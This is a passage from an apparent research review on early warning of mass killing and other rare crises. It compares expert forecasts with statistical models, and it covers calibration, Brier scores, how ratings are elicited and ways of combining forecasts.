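Over about 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from people who commented or advised on politics for a living, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts gave probabilities for fairly ordinary developments, usually by dividing 100 percent between no change, more of something and less of it. Some forecasts covered the next year or two, and others up to ten years. Tetlock also scored forecasts on the same questions from a random generator, which gave every outcome an equal chance, and from simple rules that extended recent trends.

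In *Expert Judgment in Early Warnings of Mass Violence*, Tetlock (2011) summarised the scores for 27,000 probability judgements covering 55 countries. Sixty percent of the experts did no better than simple extrapolation, and 35 percent did no better than random guessing. Outcomes that experts called 90 percent likely happened about 68 percent of the time, and outcomes they called 10 percent likely happened about 30 percent of the time.

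Other writers sometimes overstate these results. By Tetlock's figures, 65 percent of experts forecast better than blind guessing and 40 percent did better than extrapolation, but the Early Warning Project's *Opinion Pool Update* (2017) cites him for the claim that experts do worse than blind guessing.

The political scientist Jay Ulfelder, who later helped lead the Early Warning Project, applied Tetlock's findings to mass killing in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling* (2011). He reasoned that if simple rules usually beat experts, and well-chosen models usually beat simple rules, then models should warn of genocide more accurately than experts do. He based the second premise on his own experience of building models.

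The argument is plausible, but it doesn't address the difficulty of predicting onsets. A rule that extends the recent past will predict that peaceful countries stay peaceful, so it will never predict a new mass killing. It would still get a good Brier score because new mass killings are rare. The earlier panel that exaggerated every risk tenfold scored worse than the base rate, although its ratings, unlike the base rate, helped identify where the risk was higher. An expert could likewise score worse than extrapolation and still be the better guide to which countries need attention.

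Tetlock's calibration figures do not apply directly to catastrophes. His questions had three possible outcomes, so each happened about a third of the time on average, and outcomes that experts gave a 10 percent chance happened more often than that. For an event with a base rate of 1 percent, a forecast of 10 percent is more likely to be too high. Tetlock warned that experts are especially badly calibrated on rare and high-stakes events, partly because they exaggerate the dangers they want others to worry about.

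### The Early Warning Project's opinion pool

The Early Warning Project was well placed to run the missing comparison of human and model forecasts of mass killing, since it had both a statistical model and a pool of people who stated probabilities. *Relative Risks of State-Led Mass Killing Onset in 2014*, which covered the project's first survey of paired votes, reported nearly 5,000 votes from at most 147 people and announced a plan to compare the resulting ranking with other forecasts.

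In April 2017 the project opened a new set of questions on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. For each country, participants estimated the chance that an armed group from that country would run a campaign that systematically killed at least 1,000 civilians there within 12 months. By September, 317 people had made 7,025 forecasts on 16 countries. The forecasters included amateurs as well as experts, so their forecasts test the judgement of an interested crowd more than that of specialists.

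The project later published the outcomes but apparently no scores against its model. Zapata's *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions* reports that four of 17 countries (Iraq, Myanmar, South Sudan and the Philippines) met the definition between April 2017 and March 2018. Samuels's report of the same title found that only South Sudan did between October 2017 and September 2018. The two periods share six months, so they are not independent tests.

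Even with published scores, a comparison would be difficult because the pool and the model were forecasting different events. The model estimates the chance that a new mass killing will begin within two years, while the pool's question also covered killings already under way. ISIS was killing civilians in Mosul before April 2017. The project dated the start of the mass killing in the Philippines to 2016 and considered two in South Sudan to have been under way since 2013. In its later analysis of the model, the project counted no onsets anywhere in 2017 or 2018. A model forecast of no onset in any of the 17 countries could therefore have been correct even if the pool was also right to expect killing in four of them.

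The pool also used newer information than the model, which the project updates once a year when new data arrive. Participants in the pool could change their forecasts at any time. The pool put the risk in Myanmar at 8 percent on 31 August 2017, six days after the start of renewed attacks on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. By 18 September it had raised the figure to 55 percent. For a country that turned out to be a "yes", the August forecast would get a Brier score of 0.85 and the September forecast 0.20. The September forecast looks much better, but by then villages were already burning and tens of thousands of people had fled. To test early warning, an evaluator would have to fix the forecast date before the killing started.

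According to Good Judgment Open's *Early Warning Project (2017-2018)* (2018), the questions covered countries that the statistical model had identified as being at increased risk, so the pool could not catch an onset in a country that the model had ranked low. The selection also puts the model at a disadvantage, because much of its skill lies in separating low-risk countries like Norway from high-risk ones like Nigeria, and the questions left out the low-risk countries.

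Deciding what had happened also took judgement. ACLED attributed 1,653 civilian deaths in Nigeria between October 2017 and September 2018 to "Fulani Ethnic Militia", well above the threshold. The project consulted specialists on Nigeria, concluded that these were many separate groups without a common campaign, and resolved the question as "no". A forecast of 10 percent would score 0.01 under that decision and 0.81 under the opposite one. Averaged across 17 countries, the difference would be 0.047, almost as large as the entire average score of 0.055 from always forecasting that year's base rate.

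The evidence about deaths can also change after the deadline. For South Sudan, ACLED had counted 497 civilian deaths in the later period, but a new study estimated 23,922 deaths of all kinds. The project resolved the question as "yes" and revised its earlier decisions on the country. In Myanmar, Médecins Sans Frontières surveyed refugees and estimated at least 6,700 Rohingya deaths, far more than news-based databases had recorded. An evaluator who relied on those databases could have marked a correct warning as a false alarm.

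An outsider could still score the pool, because the site keeps its forecasts. For one question that closed in October 2019, Good Judgment Open lists a final forecast of 10 percent and an outcome of "no". Only 29 people took part, compared with an average of 156 for the site's older questions. They made 57 forecasts in total, about two each, so many probably did not return to the question as the year went on. A useful comparison would use forecasts from each question's opening weeks and re-estimate the model for the same event and 12-month period.

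### Other contests between people and models

The largest recent contest in political forecasting is the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes results from 1,085 users and 398 questions over eight months. The questions included one on the price of petrol in Nairobi and others on battle deaths, elections, disease and interest rates.

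Benjamin and colleagues built a system called SAGE and randomly divided its 547 participants into three groups. One group saw historical data, another also saw a model's forecast, and the third could adjust the model's settings as well. The system combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to people and models that had done well. SAGE was more accurate than a baseline of people who had no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the model's output also did better than those who saw only the data.

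Historical charts and the main model's forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions. Those questions had a clear series of past numbers, such as an interest rate. For questions without such a series, including those on leaders resigning, the team's other models either covered very few cases or performed poorly. The competition therefore shows that a model can help people forecast quantities with a long history, but it provides much less evidence about events like the collapse of a government.

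*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reuses 1,055 of the competition's forecasts, made by 111 people on 52 yes-or-no questions. It also uses 21,302 forecasts from 500 members of the public on 422 questions from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of people and language models. The analysis converts each probability into a yes or no, which works for questions with outcomes near even odds. But at a 50 percent cutoff, the pool's August forecast of 8 percent for Myanmar and a forecast of 0.1 percent for Norway would both become "no".

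Contests between conflict models have not yet included human forecasters. For the VIEWS contest described earlier, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) lists a judging committee of people with experience of forecasting or humanitarian work. The organisers could have asked the committee members for their own forecasts at the deadline. This would have allowed a direct comparison with the models on thousands of country-months, though mostly for wars already in progress.

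### Fields with more events

Currency crises are more common than civil wars, and anyone can check their dates against exchange rates. *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, by Andrew Berg, Eduardo Borensztein and Catherine Pattillo (2005), examined models that staff at the International Monetary Fund had tracked since 1999. Two models had horizons of up to 24 months, and two from the private sector had horizons of only a few months. The paper compared the models with credit agencies' ratings of governments and with private analysts' scores for the risk of a currency crisis.

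One long-horizon model did well against both guesswork and the experts' ratings. The evidence on the other long-horizon model was unclear, and the private-sector models generally performed poorly, so the study supports only that one model. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because with a 24-month window a single crisis determines the outcome of 24 consecutive monthly forecasts, and 1,000 forecasts may contain only a few independent tests. The agencies were also rating the risk that a government would default on its debt, rather than the risk of a currency crisis. Thailand's currency collapsed in 1997 without a government default, so a good debt rating could have been correct and still have counted as a miss.

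Banks offer a clearer comparison because supervisors inspect nearly all of them. American examiners visit a bank, read its loan files, question its managers and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. The grade was called CAMEL, after capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity, and became CAMELS when regulators added sensitivity to market risk. Between visits, supervisors can run a statistical model on the accounts every bank files each quarter.

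Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther's *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998) compared examiners' ratings of US banks with a model's predictions. Once a rating was more than one or two quarters old, the model was usually better at predicting whether the bank would survive. Because many ratings were older than that, the ratings as a whole were substantially less accurate than the model. Cole and Gunther credited the model's advantage to new data on every bank each quarter and to the accuracy of the accounts.

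Examiners' information can stay useful for longer when it supplements public data than when it replaces it. In *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez (1999) found that the last examination remained informative about a bank's current condition for six to twelve quarters. The information lost its value faster for troubled banks, which supervisors most need to understand. However, they measured current condition by the bank's next rating, so they were testing one examiner's judgement against another's.

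Bank supervisors also influence the outcome. A rating of 4 or 5 leads to closer supervision, which may save the bank and make the rating look wrong. A poor rating may also contribute to the authorities' decision about when to close a failing bank, which makes the rating look right. Studies of political ratings seldom face the second problem, because ratings agencies don't decide whether the events they predict happen.

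In food security, experts issue regular projections for thousands of districts. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, classifies districts on a five-phase scale from minimal food insecurity to famine. Its analysts use rainfall, harvests, prices and reports of conflict to project conditions about four and eight months ahead. *How Accurate Is Food Security Early Warning?* (Richard Choularton and Krishna Krishnamurthy, 2019) compared projections for Ethiopia with FEWS NET's own later assessments and found that most of the projections were right.

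Accuracy has the same weakness here as with rare onsets, because an analyst who projects no change anywhere is right about every district that stays in the same phase but misses every deterioration. Evaluators therefore need to separately score the districts that enter a crisis.

Bo Pieter Johannes Andrée and colleagues (2020) came closer to this in the World Bank working paper *Predicting Food Crises*, which concentrates on new outbreaks of crisis. Their statistical forecasts compared favourably with the experts' outlooks, particularly at longer horizons. But the researchers fitted the model to FEWS NET's assessments and scored both sets of forecasts against later assessments from the same source. If FEWS NET's analysts regularly overlooked hunger in a region, the model could miss it too, and the test would score both as correct.

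Research on violent reoffending has produced many more direct comparisons. The HCR-20, a widely used guide for clinicians, lists 20 risk factors, of which ten concern a person's history, five their current mental state and five their future circumstances. The assessor scores each factor and then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high without a fixed formula, a method psychologists call structured professional judgement. An actuarial scale such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide instead adds up points whose values come from the records of past offenders.

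*The Efficacy of Violence Prediction*, by Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid (2010), combined 28 reports that had each tested more than one instrument. All nine instruments, including the HCR-20 and the actuarial guide, predicted violence about equally well, with moderate accuracy. Yang and colleagues considered them interchangeable for prediction alone. However, their analysis used numerical scores for the HCR-20, so it tested the factors and how assessors scored them, but not the assessors' final judgement.

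Kevin Douglas, James Ogloff and Stephen Hart (2003) tested that last step in *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*. They followed 100 patients after release from psychiatric care and searched several kinds of records for later violence. Assessors' final judgements of low, moderate or high risk predicted violence even after adjustment for the total score on the 20 factors, so the judgements added information that the total did not contain. With only 100 patients, the size of that improvement is uncertain.

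### Recent information and consistent weights

Two factors could explain these mixed results. Experts may do relatively well over short periods because they have recent information that is not yet in a dataset. Formulas may do well because they always apply the same weight to the same evidence, while a person can be swayed by a vivid detail or a bad mood.

The bank ratings give good evidence that the age of information matters. The examiner's judgment is fixed when the rating is given, so the rating's loss of accuracy over the following quarters must come from changes at the bank. The hunger forecasts fit this explanation, since the model did best relative to experts over longer horizons, when the latest news from a district matters less. The poor record of the private sector's short-horizon currency models fits too, although a badly designed model can fail at any horizon.

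But in these fields, either the experts or the model can have the more recent information. Political experts can use that day's news, while the Early Warning Project's model relies on annual data. In banking, the model had current figures, while the examiner's visit was months old. An organisation that asks experts for ratings once a year loses most of the benefit of their more recent information.

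Consistent weighting has weaker support because few studies hold the information constant. Tetlock's rules beat most experts with far less information than the experts had, which suggests that the experts used theirs badly, but not necessarily inconsistently. The experts were also overconfident, and an expert can weigh evidence the same way every time and still state probabilities that are too extreme. For an outcome that happens a third of the time, always saying "one third" gives a Brier score of 0.222. Saying 90 percent for outcomes that happen 68 percent of the time adds 0.048, more than a fifth of that score. An evaluator could remove much of this loss by adjusting the probabilities, without changing how the experts think.

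Goldstone mentions a better test from university admissions. Committees that weighed letters of recommendation and personal qualities along with grades and test scores predicted students' later grades no better than a formula that used only the grades and test scores. In the study of psychiatric patients, by contrast, judgement added something to a sum of the same factors. But that sum weighted every factor equally, and judgement might have added less to a formula with weights fitted to past patients.

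A direct test for political risk would give experts and a model the same country data on the same day and score their ratings, then score a second set of expert ratings made with access to current news. The difference in scores between the two expert sets would measure the value of recent information, and the difference between the first set and the model would measure how much better one combined the data than the other.

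### Combining a model with experts

Goldstone advised governments to have separate teams assess each country with the model and with qualitative analysis, then defend their conclusions where they disagreed. Two independent methods would both be wrong in only 4 percent of cases by the calculation described earlier, so he expected joint warnings to be right 96 percent of the time.

That figure is much too high for rare events. Goldstone multiplied the two error rates, which gives the chance that both methods are wrong about a randomly chosen country, but officials need to know how often a joint warning is wrong. The table shows the results for the earlier example of 20 onsets in 1,000 country-years, if each method classifies 80 percent of onsets and 80 percent of quiet cases correctly and their errors are independent within each group.

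| What the methods predict | Onsets | Quiet cases | Share with an onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both predict an onset | 12.8 | 39.2 | 24.6% |
| They disagree | 6.4 | 313.6 | 2.0% |
| Both predict stability | 0.8 | 627.2 | 0.1% |

Joint warnings are right about a quarter of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for either method alone, and would let a government concentrate on 52 cases instead of 212. However, they catch 12.8 of the 20 onsets instead of 16. If the experts repeated half of the model's 196 false alarms because both had used the same misleading data, joint warnings would be right at most 14 percent of the time.

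Disagreements make up 32 percent of cases in this example, or about 51 of 160 countries every year, and on average those countries have exactly the base rate of risk. A government could not ignore them, since they contain almost a third of the onsets, but investigating them all would take many specialists.

Goldstone set out rules for this investigation. If the model places a country in the highest tenth of risk and the expert expects stability, the expert has to show convincingly that the model's data are wrong. If the country is in the second or third tenth, the expert can overrule the model by showing that at least two of three conditions hold: the state's finances are secure, the elite is united or its opponents are weak, and popular discontent has no effective organisation. If the expert expects instability and the model forecasts stability, the expert's view deserves most weight for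 countries just below the middle of the ranking. Goldstone trusted the model's forecasts of stability for the safest countries.

His favourite cases are those where the expert can name the factor the model lacks. The model repeatedly predicted instability in The Gambia, a poor democracy that stayed stable from 1970 to 1994. A specialist could have explained that the government lived well on re-exports and smuggling into neighbouring countries that used a different currency. The same specialist should then have watched that income, because losing it would put the country at risk. Senegal closed the border in 1993, a devaluation in January 1994 made smuggling less profitable, and the army took power in July.

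The Gambia example shows how the method should work, but Goldstone chose it knowing how it ended. An analyst can find a special source of stability in nearly any country, and many of those explanations would be wrong. Goldstone also justified the strict rule for the highest tenth by citing the crisis rate of about 90 percent in the matched sample. The later test on all countries found a rate of 11 percent, so an expert who called every country in the top tenth stable would have been right about 89 percent of the time. Goldstone was right that such a country deserves attention, but the model alone does not justify presuming that a crisis is coming.

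Nobody appears to have tested his rules on a set of countries fixed in advance. He acknowledged that the accuracy of qualitative analysis was unknown and urged analysts to replace phrases such as "substantial risk" with numbers so that someone could measure their accuracy.

A rule for disagreements can at least be simple. One possibility is to ask a second expert to break the tie. If the model and both experts are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, the final answer is right 89.6 percent of the time:

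0.8 × 0.8 + (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.896

This is close to Goldstone's hope of cutting the error rate to 10 percent or less, but it depends on a second expert who doesn't share the first one's mistakes. It also concerns accuracy over all cases, and in most of them no event occurred.

Forecasters who state probabilities can combine them without forcing a yes or no. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when a less accurate forecast improves a better one. Let g be the better forecast, f the weaker one and y the outcome. The combined forecast moves some fraction of the way from g to f:

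combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

The fraction λ that gives the lowest Brier score, and the resulting improvement, are:

best λ = −average of (f − g)(g − y) ÷ average of (f − g)²

improvement = [average of (f − g)(g − y)]² ÷ average of (f − g)²

The weaker forecast helps if it tends to differ from the better one in the direction of the truth, which can't be determined from its accuracy alone.

Suppose ten of 100 countries will have an onset, and a model gives every country a 10 percent chance, for a Brier score of 0.090. An expert gives 20 countries a 70 percent chance and the other 80 a 5 percent chance. Six of the 20 have an onset, so the expert greatly exaggerates their risk, which is 30 percent, and scores 0.112, about 24 percent worse than the model. But the best combination of the two, which moves the model's forecasts 35 percent of the way towards the expert's, scores 0.081, about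 10 percent better than the model alone. It gives the 20 countries about a 31 percent chance and the others about 8 percent.

Tiwari and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in practice. They asked four language models for probabilities on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical method. After calibration, the best model's Brier score was about 25 percent worse than that of the existing forecasts. Adding the models still improved those forecasts by 3.35 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 4.9 percent). The corrections were larger when the market or crowd had few participants.

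The language models made their forecasts after the events. Tiwari and colleagues used only models with knowledge cutoffs before the events, but could not rule out that some outcomes had leaked into the training data. The study also does not compare specialists with a conflict model. It does show that evaluators should measure what a source adds, and that a source can lose a head-to-head comparison and still deserve some weight.

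When the language models could see the existing forecast before answering, their measured contribution fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 on the Brier scale. Benjamin and colleagues found that skilled people did better when they saw a model's forecast. The two results are compatible, because seeing a good forecast can improve a person's answer while reducing what that answer adds to the forecast. An organisation could get both benefits by collecting each expert's estimate before showing the model's, then letting the expert revise it.

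Tetlock proposed asking less of experts. They would name past situations that resemble the present one and signs that should change an observer's mind, and other specialists would turn these answers into probabilities. Suppose a model puts the risk of an onset at 2 percent, and experts judge that a purge of moderate officers is five times as likely before an onset as at other times. After such a purge, the odds would rise from 2:98 to 10:98, or a probability of about 9 percent. This calculation keeps the model's base rate and adds news the model lacks. But it needs a believable estimate of how much more likely the purge is before an onset, and applying it to several related signs would repeat the error described earlier with RYAN's indicators. Tetlock presented this as a design to try and reported no results.

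### From common events to rare ones

Bank failures and violent crimes are easier to study than massacres, but they may also be easier for both experts and models to predict. A bank examiner learns within a few years which of hundreds of banks failed, while a specialist on one country may never see a genocide begin there. Tetlock lists weather forecasters, master bridge players and race handicappers among the few well-calibrated groups of experts, and all three find out quickly and often whether they were right. Evidence that bank examiners or clinicians judge risk well is therefore only weak evidence that experts can judge the risk of events that hardly ever happen.

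Rare events are also hard for models, which need past events to fit, and those events must resemble the next one. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* notes that algorithms beat people in many fields but calls geopolitics "algorithm-unfriendly", because its data are hard to quantify and comparable cases are hard to identify. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, simple time-series models tended to beat more complex ones designed for particular topics, partly because few questions had resolved, which left the team little to learn from. If rarity weakens both experts and models, results from banking cannot show which it weakens more.

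Waiting for enough catastrophes to compare a model with a panel is impractical. Suppose each has an AUC of around 0.8, and the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.5. On a standard approximation, a study would need about 55 onsets for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 in AUC, and about 220 onsets for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. The Early Warning Project's backtest had 33 onsets in 27 years. At that rate, 55 onsets would take about 45 years and 220 would take about 180.

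Ulfelder suggested forecasting smaller atrocities instead, such as the killing of more than 25 noncombatants in a quarter or more than 100 in a year, in countries where this was not already happening. These are proxy events, which are more common and less severe than the catastrophe itself, so they would give evaluators more cases to score. Forecasting them might also leave more time to prevent a larger massacre. They are closer to the real target than bank failures are, because a mass killing normally crosses the smaller threshold first. But Ulfelder warned from experience that changes in the scale of violence against civilians are extremely hard to predict. A panel that is good at predicting which cases will reach 100 deaths might therefore be unable to predict which will reach 1,000.

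The comparisons below differ enough in their events and measures that counting wins for each side would be misleading.

| Comparison | Cases | Horizon and information | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock: experts and simple rules | 27,000 judgements on 55 countries | About one to ten years; experts had far more information | Scores for stated probabilities | 60% of experts did no better than extrapolation | Mostly ordinary trends, few onsets |
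| Early Warning Project: pool and model | 17 countries a year; four and one "yes" outcomes in overlapping years | Pool: 12 months, updated at any time; model: two years, updated yearly | No scores published | Unknown | The two forecast different events |
| Benjamin and colleagues: people with and without models | 398 questions | Questions within an eight-month contest; some people saw model forecasts | Accuracy of probability forecasts | People and models together beat people alone | Main model covered only 177 questions |
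| Berg and colleagues: currency models and ratings | Monthly forecasts from 1999 | Up to 24 months; models used economic data | Forecasts against later crises | One long-horizon model beat ratings and analysts | Few independent crises |
| Cole and Gunther: bank model and examiners | US banks | Quarterly accounts against ratings of varying age | Identification of later failures | Model better once ratings were one or two quarters old | Supervisors influence failures |
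| Andrée and colleagues: hunger model and FEWS NET | Districts in food-insecure countries | Several months; experts had local reports | Prediction of new food crises | Model compared best at longer horizons | FEWS NET also supplied the outcomes |
| Yang and colleagues: nine violence instruments | 28 reports | Follow-up varied between reports | Strength of the relation with later violence | About equal | Did not test final judgements |
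| Douglas and colleagues: final judgement and total score | 100 patients | After release; both used the same 20 factors | Relation with later violence | Judgement added to the score | Small sample |

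## Experiments on how ratings are elicited and combined

An organisation that relies on expert judgement can change how it trains its raters, what kind of answer it asks for and how it combines the answers. Experiments have shown that some of these changes make forecasts of ordinary political events more accurate, but hardly any experiments have covered events as rare as the collapse of a state.

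### Training, teams and selection

The largest experiments come from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university groups in a forecasting tournament that IARPA began in 2011. Participants gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and they could change them until the question closed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results for 199 questions from the first two years.

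The project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning online. They also received instruction in working together, so the team results include its effect.

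Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The table halves their second-year scores to match the usual scale for yes-or-no events, on which always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Second-year condition | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
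| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered individuals' scores by 8 percent. Untrained teams scored 18 percent lower than untrained individuals, and trained teams scored 28 percent lower than untrained individuals. The first year's results were similar. Teams had a smaller advantage in the first week, which matters most for early warning, than in the last week. In the second year, the effect of training was statistically significant only in the middle two weeks.

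The superforecasters were the top 2 percent of the first year's participants, grouped into teams of 12. Their scores were about half those of untrained individuals or lower, and did not slip back towards the average, which suggests that their first-year results were not mainly luck. But the project chose them for their records, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of elite teams from the ability and effort of their members. Superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

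The Early Warning Project borrowed several of these methods for its opinion pool on mass killing. Participants could see the group's combined forecast and discuss it in comments, but they did not work in teams. In the tournament's first year, some people also worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts. Without training, they scored 0.195 in the middle two weeks, compared with 0.200 for people who did not see others' forecasts and 0.165 for teams. Most of the benefit of teams in that period therefore seems to have come from working together, and a pool that only shows participants other people's forecasts may not provide that benefit.

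The project also used an algorithm to combine individual forecasts. It gave some forecasters more weight than others, gave older forecasts less weight, and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100 percent. Mellers and colleagues credit statistical algorithms with improving the combined forecasts but give no Brier score for this one, so its effect can't be compared with those of training and teams.

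Pushing forecasts towards the extremes makes sense when each person holds a different piece of the evidence. If ten people each have a separate reason to say 70 percent, their reasons together justify more than 70 percent. One simple method squares the odds, which turns 70 percent into about 84 percent. But this method can be dangerous for rare events, because it turns 3 percent into 0.1 percent. If the true risk were 3 percent, the adjustment would worsen the expected Brier score by only 3 percent but the expected logarithmic score by about 55 percent.

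The direction of the adjustment also depends on the starting point. If the base rate is 1 percent, a group that says 3 percent has found reasons for extra concern. Squaring the change in the odds from the base rate, rather than the odds, would raise the forecast to about 9 percent. An organisation that copied the tournament's general approach without considering base rates could therefore turn a forecast above the base rate into one below it.

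Mellers and colleagues do not report how many of the 199 questions concerned events as rare as state failure. Even if every question had asked about the onset of political instability in a randomly chosen country, forecasters would have seen only about one onset, because the average question stayed open for 102 days and the Task Force's base rate is about 2 percent a year. The size of the improvements doesn't carry over to events this rare either. Trained teams' Brier scores were 0.055 better than untrained individuals' in the middle two weeks, and that difference is more than five times the Brier score from always stating a base rate of 1 percent.

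One question did involve a surprise. It asked whether, under the tournament's definition of a lethal confrontation, a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at around 20 percent, the base rate for such periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the event counted as a "yes". Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.655 of untrained individuals. Steady forecasts of 15 and 19 percent would have earned about the same scores. This one question cannot show that training makes people worse at anticipating surprises, because a forecast of 15 percent may have been reasonable.

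### Words and numbers

Many governments and companies ask experts for a phrase or a grade instead of a probability. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how a phrase misled President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent but wrote in their report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

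Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to estimate how much accuracy forecasts lose when expressed in such phrases. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. Two categories correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which indicate only that something is probably true, and three correspond to low, medium and high confidence. US intelligence guidelines use seven.

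| Forecasts rounded to | Untrained individuals: average loss | All forecasters: average loss | Superforecasters: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 15.0% | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three categories | 5.9% | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven equal categories | 0.5% | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven categories, narrower at the ends | 0.5% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original scores were close to zero, so even a small added error was a large proportional increase. Their median losses were lower, at 142 percent for two categories and 10 percent for seven equal ones. For untrained individuals, seven categories preserved nearly all the useful information. Training and teamwork were associated with a greater ability to use fine distinctions, while education and numeracy added little after Friedman and colleagues controlled for forecasting skill.

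A calibrated forecaster loses proportionally more from rounding near zero because the original score there is so small. Suppose an event has a true risk of 1 percent and a forecaster says so. The expected Brier score is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. The lowest of seven equal categories runs from 0 to about 14 percent, so rounding changes the forecast to about 7 percent:

added error = (0.07 − 0.01)² = 0.0036

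Moving a correct forecast of 1 percent to 7 percent adds 0.0036 to an expected Brier score of 0.0099, making it 36 percent worse. Moving a correct forecast of 44 percent to 50 percent adds the same amount to a score of 0.2464, making it only 1.5 percent worse. The error also matters more in practice near zero. A government that would act at a risk of 3 percent needs to know whether the risk is 1 or 7 percent, but few decisions depend on whether it is 44 or 50 percent. In the Early Warning Project's backtest, forecasts averaged 8 percent for countries with an onset and 3 percent for countries without one, and both averages would fall in the lowest of seven equal categories.

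Whether real forecasters lose this much depends on how informative their small probabilities are. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only forecasts below about 14 percent, superforecasters' Brier scores became 86 percent worse on average. Across all forecasters, the average loss was 3.4 percent, but the median score improved by 0.5 percent on the Brier score and 7.5 percent on the logarithmic score. Rounding helped because many people were too certain, and raising a forecast of zero to 7 percent reduces the error when the event happens. About 19 percent of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent, and Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100 percent made early in a question's life came true only about 70 percent of the time.

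The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* quotes Friedman as saying that forecasters can reliably distinguish a 5 percent risk from a 2 percent risk. That post relied on an earlier conference paper. The published results support precision at probabilities near zero for superforecasters, but not for ordinary participants.

Another reason for caution is that everyone in the study answered in numbers, not words. Friedman and colleagues rounded the numbers afterwards, because a phrase like "high confidence" can't be scored reliably when one person means 70 percent by it and another means 90. Participants also made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results may not apply to risks over several years.

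Panels that prefer categories could compromise by making them narrower at the ends of the scale. The last row of the table shows that this cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40 to 6 percent. A panel on rare events could use even narrower ranges that double, such as 0.5 to 1 percent, 1 to 2 percent and 2 to 4 percent. Rounding a correct forecast of 1 percent to 1.5 percent would make the expected score only about 0.3 percent worse.

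### Splitting an outcome into scenarios

How an organisation divides up a question can also change the answer. Suppose a panel puts the chance that a government loses control of its capital within a year at 5 percent. When asked about each possible first cause separately, the panel gives 3 percent to a coup, 3 percent to a rebel advance, 2 percent to a mass uprising, 2 percent to fighting between branches of the security forces and 1 percent to anything else. These add up to 11 percent, but they should add up to 5 percent because only one cause can come first.

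Part of the increase can be a genuine correction, because a list reminds people of paths to collapse that a general question may not bring to mind. But a detailed scenario is also easier to picture, and people tend to treat what they can easily picture as likely. Adding detail can't make a scenario more probable, since a coup led by young officers after a lost battle is one kind of coup. People may also be reluctant to give a probability below 1 percent. If they give at least 1 percent to each of 20 scenarios, the total will be at least 20 percent however safe the country is.

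The total alone doesn't show which answer is better. If the true risk were 2 percent, the panel's original 5 percent would have an expected Brier score of 0.0205, and the 11 percent total would score 0.0277, about a third worse. If the true risk were 10 percent because the panel had overlooked the rebels, the 11 percent total would be better. An organiser can compare both figures with the base rate, then ask the panel to explain the difference. If the panel decides to keep 5 percent, scaling the scenario probabilities down in proportion would leave about 1.4 percent for a coup.

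A similar problem arises when an index of ratings splits some dangers into more indicators than others. If the index gives equal weight to three indicators of coup risk and one of famine risk, coups count for three times as much as famine, even if nobody thinks they are three times as important.

The Good Judgment Project gave some participants scenario training that warned against this error, in which the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100 percent. In the first year, these participants forecast better than untrained people but worse than those trained in probability. The training included several other lessons, so the result doesn't show how much this warning helped by itself, or how much splitting distorts forecasts of rare events.

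### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts and gives the better ones more influence, whereas training tries to improve every expert. The model treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis to be checked against data (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019).

The analyst first writes calibration questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know. For example, the analyst might ask a panel on political violence how many people died in fighting in a certain province last quarter. Each expert answers each question with three numbers: a low value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

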